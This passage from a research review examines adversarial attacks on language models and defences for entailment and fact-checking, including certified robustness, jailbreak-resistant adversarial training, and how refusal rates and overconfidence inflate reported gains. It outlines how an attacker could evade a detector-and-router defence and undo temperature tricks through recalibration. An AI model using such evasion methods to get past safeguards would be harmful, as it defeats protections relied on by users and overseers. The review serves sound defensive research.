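On SICK, an entailment dataset, PURE raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 20.8% to 38.7% but lowered clean accuracy from 86.9% to 84.3%. FreeLB, which trains on perturbed word vectors, reached 28.1% under attack, and PGD, an older method of that type, reached 37.2%. PURE helped Qwen2.5, a model that generates text, much less than it helped BERT. On film reviews under TextFooler, it raised Qwen2.5's accuracy from 5.7% to 9.1% and BERT's from 6.3% to 30.4%. Wang and colleagues think that several directions matter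 in generative models, so removing one isn't enough.

### A hybrid of the three

In June 2026, Abouzaid and colleagues combined these three defences using Llama 3 8B, also a generative model. They built one defended version of the model, or "expert", for each defence. The entropy expert refuses a claim if its first-token entropy is above a threshold, the certainty expert refuses if it is unsure, and the geometric expert always answers.

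A small neural network then determines how the experts are used, based on 31 features of the input and of the experts' behaviour, such as the word count, the entropy, the stated certainty, and how far the geometric step moved the hidden states. The ML Routing version uses the network to select a single expert, while LWV Fusion uses it to weight each expert's prediction in an average.

At least one of the router's features couldn't be computed outside the laboratory. Abouzaid and colleagues list the "semantic shift between original and perturbed inputs", but a real defender receives only the perturbed text. If the router used this feature in the tests, it had a direct clue to which inputs were attacks. Five other features identify the dataset.

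Of the four main datasets, only FEVER is about verifying claims. The others contain questions that require several facts (HotpotQA), common sense (CommonsenseQA) or an understanding of social situations (Social IQA). FEVER supplies Wikipedia evidence for its claims, but Abouzaid and colleagues don't describe giving it to the model. To measure certainty, they ask the model whether it answered correctly "based on your internal knowledge". If the model saw only the claims, it had to recall facts, and the results are weak evidence about entailment.

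They attacked the data with four recipes built on TextAttack. The table shows the undefended model's accuracy on FEVER and the average rise in entropy they report for each recipe.

| Attack | Accuracy on FEVER | Rise in entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.76% | |
| TextFooler | 35.04% | 0.55 |
| PWWS | 20.37% | 0.48 |
| Character-level typos | 11.72% | 0.12 |
| TextBugger | 2.36% | 0.30 |

The two most damaging attacks raised entropy the least, which is a problem for a defence that relies on entropy. Typos did more harm than synonyms, so a spelling corrector would have been a useful comparison.

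### What refusal hides

ML Routing had the highest accuracy on attacked FEVER claims, 89.38%, but Abouzaid and colleagues calculate accuracy only on the claims that a system answers. ML Routing refused 81.11% of the attacked claims and answered the other 18.89%, so it correctly answered about 17% of all attacked claims (0.8938 × 18.89%). The last two columns of the next table show the same calculation for every system.

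| System | Refused | Accuracy on answered claims | Correct, of all claims | Wrong, of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 24.46% | 24% | 76% |
| Entropy expert | 56.38% | 58.10% | 25% | 18% |
| Certainty expert | 43.00% | 63.45% | 36% | 21% |
| Geometric expert | 0% | 76.25% | 76% | 24% |
| FreeLB | 0% | 67.29% | 67% | 33% |
| LWV Fusion | 70.09% | 77.35% | 23% | 7% |
| ML Routing | 81.11% | 89.38% | 17% | 2% |

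ML Routing answered fewer attacked claims correctly than the undefended model did. The 64.92-point gain in the paper's abstract is the difference between ML Routing's 89.38% accuracy on a fifth of the claims and the undefended model's 24.46% accuracy on all of them.

Refusing still has value, because ML Routing gave a wrong answer to only 2% of the claims. It could be a good choice when wrong answers would do serious harm and a person can review whatever the system refuses, but the geometric expert is far more useful if nobody can review four-fifths of the attacked claims.

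The case for ML Routing is much stronger on clean claims. It refused 14.11% of them and got 95.10% of the rest right, which is about 81.7% of all clean claims. The geometric expert refused none and got 81.65% right. ML Routing therefore got about as many claims right as the geometric expert, but got only about 4% wrong, compared with about 18%.

The same correction applies to two technical datasets that the systems hadn't been trained on. ML Routing refused 79.11% of the attacked questions about climate science and answered 84.14% of the rest correctly. It therefore answered about 18% of all the questions correctly, compared with 27% for the undefended model. On 80 questions about aerospace engineering, ML Routing answered about 32% correctly and the undefended model about 45%.

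Abouzaid and colleagues also tried the hybrid on prompt injections and on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety rules. ML Routing refused 97.31% of one set of jailbreaks and 85.69% of another. But a system that refused everything would score 100%, and they list no refusal rate for harmless requests alongside these figures. They used a different entropy threshold for each of the three attack datasets, from 0.67 to 4.60, and someone deploying the system wouldn't know in advance which one to apply.

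### Figures that don't fit together

Abouzaid and colleagues define attack success as the share of attacked inputs that lead to a wrong prediction, but in several rows their figure is the share that the system didn't refuse. On FEVER, for example, LWV Fusion refused 70.09% and has a listed success rate of 29.91%, which add up to 100%. This counts every answered claim as a successful attack, even though most of those answers were right. The entropy expert's row has the same problem.

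Other rows fit neither reading. The success rate listed for ML Routing is 13.23%, but ML Routing answered 2% of the claims wrongly and did not refuse 19%. The geometric expert never refuses, so its accuracy and the attack's success rate should add up to 100%, but they add up to 109%. FreeLB's add up to exactly 110%, which suggests a misprint in one of the two numbers.

Some table cells still contain "TBC", including the entropy and certainty experts' refusal rates on clean data, which are essential for judging a detector. Abouzaid and colleagues say in one place that they calculated each dataset's entropy threshold from the average entropy on that dataset. If so, the entropy expert may refuse a large share of ordinary questions.

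The geometric expert's results are surprising too. PURE slightly lowered BERT's clean accuracy on SICK and barely helped a generative model, but here a similar step accompanied a 30-point rise in Llama's clean accuracy on FEVER. Better fine-tuning for the task seems a more likely cause than removing one direction. The study doesn't include an identical model without the geometric step, which would settle the question.

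FreeLB's results vary widely between datasets. It scored 74.11% on clean CommonsenseQA questions but only 22.11% on attacked ones, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The undefended model scored 48.03% on the attacked questions. On attacked Social IQA questions, FreeLB did better, scoring 65.03% against the undefended model's 40.60%. Abouzaid and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to the difference between the small vector changes used in training and the whole-word changes used in the attacks. That could explain why FreeLB did not help on CommonsenseQA, but not why it scored so far below the undefended model.

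### Why an adaptive attack is the missing test

All of these results depend on what the attacker knew. Abouzaid and colleagues don't say whether they searched for new edits against each defended system or reused edits made for the undefended one. Reused edits are a much weaker test, as the results for Yoo and Qi's retrained BERT showed. The attacks also don't seem to have been ordinary searches, because the undefended model's accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 44.00% to 50.99% under attack. That can't happen if an attack edits only the questions that the model gets right.

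Gupta and colleagues' test was probably stronger. TextFooler needed about twice as many queries on MNLI once they added the rewriter, so it seems to have queried the rewriter and classifier together. They didn't design an attack on the rewriter itself, which they argue would be difficult because the attacker can't see the rewriter's internal scores. They still advise anyone who uses the rewriter to check this.

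An adaptive attack on the hybrid would search for edits that lower the probability of the correct label without pushing the entropy above the FEVER threshold of 1.62 or making the model output that it is unsure. It could then try to steer the router towards whichever expert was easiest to fool. Yin and colleagues took only the first step towards such an attack, by continuing the search until the classifier was confident, and detection rates fell.

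Research on images shows that detectors can fail against attacks designed to evade them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) re-examined ten detectors using attacks designed to fool both the detector and the classifier, and concluded that the signs the detectors looked for weren't intrinsic to attacked images. Abouzaid and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested their whole system against such adaptive attacks, and leave this to future work.

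An attacker who wants to stop a fact-checker from confirming a true claim succeeds if the system refuses to answer. ML Routing refused 14% of clean FEVER claims and 81% of attacked ones, so such an attacker would usually succeed with the same edits that the defence is supposed to stop.

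## Can robustness to word changes be proved?

When an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. A certificate proves that no combination of word substitutions from a given list changes the model's answer on a given input. Researchers have produced certificates for small entailment classifiers, and for models as large as BERT on sentiment and news topic classification. Searches of recent papers found no certified entailment results for a current large language model.

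The simplest proof would be to run the model on every permitted version of the text. But a ten-word sentence with eight substitutes for each word has 9¹⁰ versions, or about 3.5 billion. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) reports a median of 10³¹ versions for film reviews. Some short hypotheses have few enough versions for a computer to check them all. If only three words have substitutes, with eight for each, there are 729 versions.

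Another method puts interchangeable words in a group and treats each group as one word, as Jones and colleagues do for typos. This works badly for synonyms, because chains of near-synonyms connect words with opposite meanings. Jia and colleagues found that a single group would contain 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary, including both "good" and "terrible".

Practical methods therefore prove something slightly weaker, and sometimes fail to certify an answer that is safe. Certified accuracy is the share of test examples that the model answers correctly and for which the method certifies the answer. Accuracy against the worst permitted edits is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under an actual attack that uses the same edits.

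### Carrying limits through the network

Interval bound propagation tracks ranges of numbers instead of individual sentences. For each number in a word's vector, it takes the lowest and highest values among the word and its substitutes. It then calculates the range of values each unit in the next layer could produce, and repeats this for each layer up to the output. The answer has a certificate if the correct label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest possible score.

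This can fail on a safe input, as a made-up example shows. Suppose "beach" has the vector (2, 1), "shore" has (3, 2) and "coast" has (4, 3), and the correct label's lead over its rival is the first number minus the second. The lead is 1 for all three words, so no substitution changes the answer. But the method records only that the first number lies between 2 and 4 and the second between 1 and 3. The lowest lead these ranges allow is 2 − 3 = −1, so the method can't certify the input, even though none of the three words has the vector (2, 3).

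This slack grows from layer to layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result for BERT, because the ranges become too wide.

Jia and colleagues kept the ranges narrow by training for them. They minimised this loss:

(1 − κ) · f + κ · u

Here f is the ordinary loss, u is the upper limit on the loss under any permitted substitution, and κ sets the balance between them. They also trained a layer that rearranges the word vectors so that the ranges fit them more closely. Without this layer, their film-review model never exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy.

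On SNLI, the attacker could change words only in the hypothesis, with at most eight substitutes per word. A language model removed substitutes that made the text much less likely. The table gives accuracy in percent for two models older than BERT. The attack is a genetic algorithm that repeatedly changes and recombines altered sentences. Data augmentation adds four randomly altered copies of each training example.

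| Training | Model | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Bag of words | 40.5 | 2.3 |
| Ordinary | Decomposable Attention | 40.3 | 1.4 |
| Data augmentation | Bag of words | 68.5 | 7.7 |
| Data augmentation | Decomposable Attention | 70.8 | 1.4 |
| Interval bounds | Bag of words | 75.0 | 72.7 |
| Interval bounds | Decomposable Attention | 73.7 | 72.4 |

The bag-of-words model trained with interval bounds therefore has an accuracy between 72.7% and 75.0% against the worst permitted edits. Its accuracy on unedited text was 79%, compared with 83% after ordinary training.

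Under attack, data augmentation did almost as well as training with interval bounds on SNLI, but on film reviews the best scores were 35.2% with augmentation and 75.0% with interval bounds. SNLI hypotheses are short, so a few random copies probably cover a much larger share of the possible attacks than they do for reviews. The low certified figures for augmented models don't prove that those models are fragile, because the ranges may be too wide for a model that wasn't trained to narrow them.

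The certified bag-of-words model is much weaker than an ordinary BERT. Yoo and Qi's BERT scored 90.3% on clean SNLI, about 11 points higher. The bag-of-words model also adds up a sentence's word vectors without regard to order, so it must give "The doctor paid the actor" and "The actor paid the doctor" the same label for any given premise, no matter how robust it is to synonym swaps.

Newer work still includes small networks. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, certify text classifiers based on LSTMs and convolutional networks. They limit how steeply each output can change as the input changes, and how quickly that slope can itself change:

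|Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|

F is the model's output, δ is the change to the word vectors, M contains the limits on slope and T contains the limits on curvature. The paper reports 90.7% certified accuracy on a Yahoo dataset, about 23.4% better than an earlier method that used only M. The improvement probably comes from training rather than from a tighter proof. M already limits the slope everywhere in the permitted region, so for a region without gaps, such as a box, the first sum is a valid limit by itself and adding the second only loosens it.

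### Voting over randomly altered copies

Randomised smoothing needs only the model's outputs, so it works for networks of any depth. The defender makes many randomly altered copies of the input, has the model classify each one, and takes the most common label. A small edit to the input can change only some of the copies, which limits how much it can change the label counts.

Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, make the copies by replacing each word with a random choice from a pool of up to 100 related words. Suppose an attacker changes "child" to "kid", and the two words' pools have 95% of their members in common. The random replacements for "kid" can then differ from those for "child" in at most 5% of copies. If the attacker can make three such changes, no label's share of the vote can move by more than:

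q = 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.143

In the worst case, the winning label loses q of the vote and the runner-up gains q, so the answer is certified if the winner leads by more than 2q. Suppose 70% of the copies vote for entailment, 20% for neutral and 10% for contradiction. The lead is 0.50 and 2q is about 0.29, so the answer is certified. Entailment would keep at least 55.7% of the vote, and neutral could reach at most 34.3%. If the pools overlapped by only 90%, 2q would be 0.54, and a lead of 0.50 would be too small to certify the answer.

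The defender estimates the vote from a sample of copies, so the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99%.

With BERT, Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% of IMDB film reviews. An ordinary BERT scored 91% on clean reviews and 20.1% under TextFooler. The size of the pool matters a great deal, as their results for a small convolutional network on the same reviews show:

| Largest pool size | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
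|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% |

Larger pools bring certified accuracy closer to clean accuracy but also make the copies less like the original. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* describes SAFER's clean accuracy falling from 96% to 82% while it gained some robustness, and attributes the drop to pools that connect unrelated words.

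Ye and colleagues tested only film and product reviews. Their method would probably work less well on entailment, because its replacement pools include words reached through chains of synonyms, and loose replacements change an entailment label more easily than a review's sentiment.

### Voting over masked copies

SAFER requires the defender to know the attacker's synonym list. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, call this unrealistic because an attacker can generate substitutes with BERT or misspell words. Their method, RanMASK, hides a random selection of words in each copy of the text. If every word the attacker changed is hidden, the copy is identical to one made from the original text with the same words hidden.

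For a text of h words with k left visible, the probability that at least one of d changed words is visible is:

Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k)

C(h, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from h. The correct label's share of the vote can't fall by more than Δ, so a share above 0.5 + Δ guarantees that it keeps a majority. The next table applies this formula to a short hypothesis and a news item.

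| Text | Visible words | Changed words | Δ | Share of vote required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-word hypothesis | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | above 75% |
| 8-word hypothesis | 2 | 2 | 0.46 | above 96% |
| 40-word news item | 4 | 1 | 0.10 | above 60% |
| 40-word news item | 4 | 5 | 0.43 | above 93% |

Hiding words would probably reduce accuracy much more on entailment than on news topics, as it did with Sample Shielding. Training a model to judge a hypothesis from two words would also strongly favour shortcuts based on words such as "nobody" or "sleeping".

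RanMASK's published results also differ between tasks. On AG-News, Zeng and colleagues hid 90% of the words, and the model classified 91.1% of clean items correctly. They certified more than half of the items against changes to any five words. On SST-2, whose film-review sentences are shorter, they certified more than half against changes to two words, but clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 83.3%. With 90% of the words hidden, accuracy on SST-2 was 49.6%, no better than guessing. They tested RanMASK on SNLI only with actual attacks and report no certificates for it.

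Their certificates are also slightly optimistic. They multiply Δ by β, the probability that the model gives the correct label to a copy of the original in which at least one of the words to be changed is visible. This makes certificates easier to obtain, but the estimate of β is an average over random choices of words, and an attacker can choose the words for which β is highest. The table above avoids this problem by setting β to 1, its largest possible value.

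### What the proofs for large language models cover

The same voting method works on a large language model, because it needs only the model's answers. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used it to certify detectors of harmful requests. They argue that attacks alone are a poor test of randomised defences, because randomness can stop an attack from finding weaknesses that exist.

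The tests used 50 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection, with a million random copies of each. For a detector built on GPT-4o, the average certified radius was 2.02 tokens, so replacing about two tokens anywhere in a typical request would not get it past the detector. The certificates don't cover insertions or deletions.

This result depends on an extremely sensitive detector, which flags a request if its average score exceeds 0.000046 on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula for the masking version shows why. If each token has a probability m of being hidden and the original score is p, the score after d replacements is at least:

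p − (1 − mᵈ)

Chen and colleagues set m to 0.1. Even with a perfect original score of 1, the formula guarantees a score of only 0.1 after one replacement and 0.01 after two. Both are above the detector's threshold but far below a majority. When they raised the threshold to 0.1 or 0.5, the average certified radius fell to zero.

A safety filter can use such a low threshold if it rarely flags ordinary requests. Chen and colleagues chose theirs using harmless prompts, although they caution that this doesn't measure the false alarm rate in general. An entailment model can't use a low threshold, because it has to choose one of three labels by vote. The defender would have to hide more than half of the words (m > 0.5) to guarantee a majority after a single replacement.

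In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) certify the robustness of language models on film-review sentiment, news topics and mathematical word problems. They have a language model shorten the input to its most informative words. They then make copies with synonyms swapped in, discard those that differ too much in meaning from the largest group, and take a vote of the model's answers on the rest. The certificate applies to the shortened text, but an attacker edits the full text. Changing one word there could alter which words the language model keeps, and so change several words of the shortened text.

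*RobustMask* (2025) applies random masking to search rankings. None of these three studies certifies entailment.

### Edits outside the proof

A certificate for one synonym list doesn't cover substitutes outside that list. Jia and colleagues allowed at most eight substitutes per word, while TextFooler considers up to 50, so their 72.7% isn't a lower limit on accuracy under TextFooler. RanMASK covers any replacement, but only up to a certified number of words. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) reports that an attack called MAYA reduced RanMASK's accuracy on AG-News to 19.8%. This is compatible with RanMASK's certificates if the successful attacks changed more words than the certificates allowed.

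All the certificates for word replacement also assume that the text keeps its length, so they don't cover "and true is true" added to the end of a hypothesis, a trigger word added to the front, a paraphrase, or an extra sentence in the premise. *CERT-ED* (2024) extends smoothing to inserted and deleted words by randomly deleting words from each copy. Against word substitutions, it outperformed RanMASK on four of five datasets, in both accuracy and the number of altered texts that its guarantee covers. Its guarantee still covers only a limited number of edits, and a paraphrase can change most of a sentence.

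Any mistake in the list of substitutions also carries over into the proof. If the list lets "girl" replace "child", a certified model must still predict entailment after the swap, even when the premise no longer supports the hypothesis. Jia and colleagues adapted their list from the attack by Alzantot and colleagues. In tests by Morris and colleagues, people gave that attack's edits low ratings for preserving meaning.

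Certificates that allow any replacement have a more basic problem on entailment, because changing one word can change the correct label. "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors" but not "There are animals indoors". A certificate against every one-word change would prove that the model gives both hypotheses the same label, so the model would be wrong about one of them. A useful certificate therefore needs a restricted list of substitutes, and someone has to check each substitute against the premise as well as the word it replaces.

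## Where do robustness gains fail to carry over?

A certificate covers an exactly defined set of edits, but the only way to learn how far other defences protect a model is to test them on attacks, datasets and training stages that their developers didn't use. Gains often shrink in these tests, and some disappear. A few apparent gains arose only because the defence disrupted the attacker's search, without making the model any harder to fool.

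### From one attack to another

Yoo and Qi's retrained BERT withstood their own attack on SNLI but did little better than before against TextFooler, although both attacks swap synonyms. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, compared attacks that differ more. They trained DeBERTa with extra examples made by DeepWordBug, which misspells words, then attacked it with DeepWordBug and with three attacks that replace whole words. The table gives accuracy under attack, in percent, without and with the extra examples, on three tasks, none of which is entailment.

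| Attack | Film reviews | Emotions in tweets | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug (used in training) | 20.1 → 37.4 | 8.3 → 29.5 | 46.2 → 56.4 |
| TextFooler | 17.8 → 22.4 | 5.8 → 4.7 | 31.6 → 33.9 |
| PWWS | 20.4 → 26.1 | 11.8 → 9.3 | 42.3 → 50.3 |
| BAE | 31.4 → 34.7 | 30.2 → 31.5 | 78.5 → 74.6 |

Accuracy under DeepWordBug rose by 10 to 21 points. Under the other attacks, it rose by two points on average and fell in three of the nine cases.

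A model may fail on a new kind of example because it is unable to handle it or because its training data contained nothing similar. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to tell these apart. They trained a model on MNLI, continued training on a small sample of the new examples, and tested it again on both MNLI and the new examples. If the small sample fixes the failures and accuracy on MNLI holds up, the original training data probably lacked similar examples. If accuracy doesn't change on either, the model itself is probably unable to handle them.

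They applied this to five of the stress tests by Naik and colleagues, using the older models ESIM and Decomposable Attention:

| Stress test | Change to the pair | Accuracy on the stress test | Accuracy on MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" after the hypothesis | Recovers almost fully | Holds up |
| Negation | "and false is not true" after the hypothesis | Recovers almost fully | Holds up |
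| Spelling errors | A misspelled word | Barely changes | Holds up |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" five times after the premise | Barely changes | Holds up |
| Numerical reasoning | New pairs about quantities | Recovers fully | Falls substantially |

ESIM recovered over 90% of the lost accuracy on the word overlap and negation tests with only 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the size of MNLI's training set. Typos, however, seem to expose a limit of the model itself, because even a version of ESIM that reads individual letters didn't learn to handle them. The length test is less informative because ESIM had lost only 2.5 points on it.

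The models probably did well on the numerical questions by learning a new shortcut, which then caused errors on MNLI. Liu and colleagues doubt that a model can learn arithmetic from 50 or 100 examples, and they found that three simple rules answer more than 80% of the questions correctly. For instance, 35% of the hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are neutral.

The gains from successful retraining may not carry over either. A model retrained on a hundred examples that end in "and false is not true" may learn only to ignore that phrase. Testing the retrained model with a differently worded tautology would check for this.

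Larger models can also get worse at the original task. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) repeated the method with RoBERTa-large on entailment questions about tables. Training on 100 to 300 altered examples improved the model's results on hypotheses whose labels changed because of the edits, but lowered its results on all three original test sets.

### From perturbed vectors to changed words

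Methods such as FreeLB perturb the word vectors during training and never show the model an altered sentence. Whether this protects against real word changes depends heavily on the dataset. Raina and colleagues also trained DeBERTa with FreeLB and the similar method PGD. This table gives its accuracy under TextFooler, in percent:

| Training | Film reviews | Emotions in tweets | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
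| Ordinary | 17.8 | 5.8 | 31.6 |
| With misspelled sentences | 22.4 | 4.7 | 33.9 |
| PGD | 19.9 | 4.9 | 45.9 |
| FreeLB | 19.5 | 4.9 | 44.1 |

On news topics, perturbing vectors worked far better than adding misspelled sentences, but it gained only about two points on film reviews and nothing on tweets. FreeLB improved BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on SICK, an entailment dataset. In Abouzaid and colleagues' study, however, Llama with FreeLB scored far below the undefended model on attacked CommonsenseQA questions.

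The most favourable evidence comes from large language models on a different task, refusing harmful requests. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, fine-tuned five open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each harmful request x, they searched for a small perturbation δ of the word vectors that made a harmful reply ŷ more likely. They then adjusted the model to lower this loss:

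−log f(y | x + δ) + log f(ŷ | x + δ)

Here f gives the probability of a reply, and y is always "Sorry, I can't do that." The loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely and the harmful reply less likely. Training also included ordinary conversations, so that the models wouldn't learn to refuse everything.

Finding each perturbation took 20 passes through the model, compared with about 2,570 for an attack that searches for actual words. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives this reduction as the reason for using the method against jailbreaks.

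Xhonneux and colleagues then tested the models with three attacks that change the text of the request. GCG appends a string of tokens, while AutoDAN and PAIR write whole prompts. All the models became more robust on average, though PAIR still often succeeded against two of them. Phi-3-mini resisted every attack when trained with a variant of the method. When they fine-tuned Gemma with this variant but left out the perturbations, it became no more robust, so the perturbations seem to have caused the improvement.

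The evidence is still limited. Each test used only 40 requests, and an attack that fails 40 times in a row could have a true success rate of up to about 7%. Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under perturbed vectors and its loss under GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 implies that they calculated this correlation from four data points, all from versions of Gemma.

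There is also reason to expect less transfer on entailment. A harmful request usually stays harmful when its wording changes slightly, so a model can safely refuse all the slightly reworded versions. On entailment, a wide limit on the perturbations can cover edits that reverse the correct answer, as a certificate for any one-word change can. A tighter limit avoids this but may leave out some synonyms an attacker would use.

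### From one dataset to another

Counterfactual data is meant to weaken shortcuts by showing the model which words matter. An annotator changes a pair's label with as small an edit as possible, such as replacing "outdoors" with "indoors", and the model trains on both versions. The standard set for NLI comes from Kaushik and colleagues, who had crowdworkers edit SNLI pairs. According to *PairCFR* (2024), each original has four edited versions, because workers produced each of the other two labels once by editing the premise and once by editing the hypothesis. The training portion has 1,666 originals, or about 8,300 pairs with the edits.

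Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested whether counterfactual edits to SNLI training pairs help on text from other sources. They trained RoBERTa-base on the original pairs alone, on the originals with their edits, and on an equally large sample of ordinary SNLI pairs, then tested each version on MNLI.

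Adding the edited pairs to the originals improved accuracy on MNLI, but the same number of ordinary pairs worked just as well. The benefit therefore seems to come from more data, not from the editing. Huang and colleagues suggest that variety matters, since the ordinary sample contained about 60,200 different four-word sequences, compared with 42,500 in the set with edits, where each edited pair repeats most of its original.

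On the negation stress test, the model trained with edited pairs did worse than the other two. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened the link between negation and contradiction. This would make sense if workers often created contradictions by adding "not", which is about the smallest edit available. All the models scored below 3% on McCoy and colleagues' HANS sentences. That figure presumably covers only the pairs whose hypothesis doesn't follow from the premise, because always answering "entailment" would get half of the full set right.

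Huang and colleagues conclude that there is no clear reason to collect edited pairs if they take as long to produce as new ones. Less restrictive editing might be more useful. In *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), automatically generated examples that changed the sentence more freely gave better results on sentiment classification than minimal edits did.

Robustness gains have carried over better when people write the training examples to fool a model, provided that collection continues for long enough. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran 20 rounds of collection, compared with three for ANLI. To make this affordable, they used only two labels and ten premises, all paragraphs from old books. Crowdworkers wrote 550 hypotheses per round under each of three conditions. Some saw no model, some tried to fool a RoBERTa-large that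 never changed, and some tried to fool one retrained after every round.

The researchers then trained a RoBERTa-large model on each collection and tested it on about 980 new hypotheses that NLI researchers had written about the same ten paragraphs without trying to fool any model. Training on the examples written against the changing model gave the highest accuracy, 84.4%. It led to 26% fewer errors than training on the examples written without a model, which implies an accuracy of about 79% for the latter. People scored 93.2%.

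The advantage had not yet appeared after the first four rounds, when the examples written without a model still gave the highest accuracy. Examples written to fool a model also cost about twice as much each, but they were useful to models other than the one they targeted. ALBERT reached 85.8% when trained on the examples written against the changing RoBERTa model, compared with 83.1% when trained on the ones written without a model.

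The gain didn't extend to new premises. On HANS and on MNLI's mismatched test set, all three final models scored about the same as the model they started from, which had been trained only on SNLI, MNLI and FEVER. Each final model was trained on up to about 700 hypotheses for each of the ten paragraphs, so much of what it learned may have been specific to them. A fact-checking system, by contrast, receives new evidence with almost every claim.

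Training on the adversarial examples did not improve performance on HANS, even though they contained fewer of the usual shortcuts. A classifier given only the hypothesis correctly labelled 69.7% of the examples written against the changing model, compared with 75.4% of those written without a model. About 7,000 cleaner examples may be too few to undo shortcuts that a model has learned from more than a million. McCoy and colleagues fixed BERT's errors on HANS, but they used 30,000 training pairs built from the same templates as the test.

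### From one training stage to the next

Developers with little data for their own task often train a model on a larger, related dataset first. Storks and Chai trained RoBERTa on MNLI before training it on conversation entailment, and it became more accurate. The extra stage can also make a model easier to attack. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (Turbal, Mazur and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models that detect hate speech, political bias and gender bias.

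They fine-tuned ten models on 600 examples of one kind of bias. They compared each with a copy that had first trained on 12,000 examples of another kind, and attacked both with TextFooler and Yoo and Qi's attack. The success rate was higher with the extra stage in 25 of the 30 combinations of model and task. This table shows four of them, in percent, without and with the extra stage:

| Model and task | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Accuracy under attack |
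|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, gender bias | 76.3 → 79.1 | 39.7 → 47.8 | 46.0 → 41.3 |
| BERT, gender bias | 76.8 → 77.8 | 43.6 → 55.8 | 43.3 → 34.4 |
| RoBERTa-large, political bias | 70.8 → 71.7 | 35.5 → 47.4 | 45.7 → 37.7 |
| Gemma 2B, political bias | 70.3 → 68.5 | 67.7 → 58.7 | 22.6 → 27.9 |

In the first three rows, a developer who compared only clean accuracy would choose the model that is easier to attack. Turbal and colleagues conclude that larger models are less affected, which holds on average within the BERT and RoBERTa families. But RoBERTa-large on political bias had the largest relative rise of all. Results were mixed for the three models with more than a billion parameters. The researchers trained these with LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

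They also tested whether the benefits of adversarial training last when a model is later trained on other tasks. They trained BERT on hate speech, then political bias, then gender bias, once with ordinary data and once with attacked examples as 10% of the data. After all three tasks, including attacked examples had raised accuracy under attack by 3.7 points on political bias and 3.0 on gender bias, but lowered it by 2.5 on hate speech, the first task BERT had learned.

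These differences are probably too small to interpret. Gender bias was the last task, so the score measured right after that stage and the final score should come from the same model, yet they differ by 3.0 points for ordinary training and 1.9 for adversarial training.

The study didn't cover entailment, but it is a reason not to assume that Storks and Chai's more accurate model would also be harder to attack.

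### Gains that disappear after recalibration

A defence can also appear to work because it hides the signal that guides the attack. TextFooler and PWWS look for words that change the model's confidence. If the model is almost 100% confident in every answer, right or wrong, all words seem equally unimportant and the attack has little information about which ones to replace.

Raina and colleagues produced this effect on purpose by changing how a finished model converts its scores into probabilities. The probability of label c is:

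p(c) = exp(l_c / T) / Σᵢ exp(lᵢ / T)

Here l_c is the model's score for label c, and T is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose a two-label model scores the correct label 3 points above the other. Deleting one word cuts that lead to 2, and deleting a different word instead cuts it to 2.8. With T at 1, the probability of the correct label falls from 0.953 to 0.881 or 0.943, so the attacker can see that the first word matters more. With T at 0.1, all three probabilities round to 1.000000.

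Changing T never changes which label has the highest score, so the model makes the same errors. An attacker can undo the effect by collecting labelled texts and choosing a new T that makes the model's confidence match its accuracy. The attacker then uses the recalibrated probabilities to search for edits and submits the resulting sentences to the original model.

The next table shows, in percent, how much this matters for DeBERTa on film reviews. Gradient normalisation rescales the updates during training, and DDi-AT is an adversarial training method that includes it.

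| Model | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under TextFooler, after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0 | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| Ordinary, with a very low T | 89.0 | 54.4 | 17.8 |
| Ordinary training with gradient normalisation | 88.6 | 47.2 | 18.8 |
| PGD with gradient normalisation | 88.6 | 58.0 | 17.7 |
| DDi-AT | 87.9 | 56.5 | 18.4 |

DDi-AT seemed to triple the model's accuracy under attack, but almost all of that gain disappeared after recalibration. The misleading result may have been unintentional, since gradient normalisation made even an ordinary model overconfident. Clean accuracy hardly changed, so checking it would not have exposed the problem.

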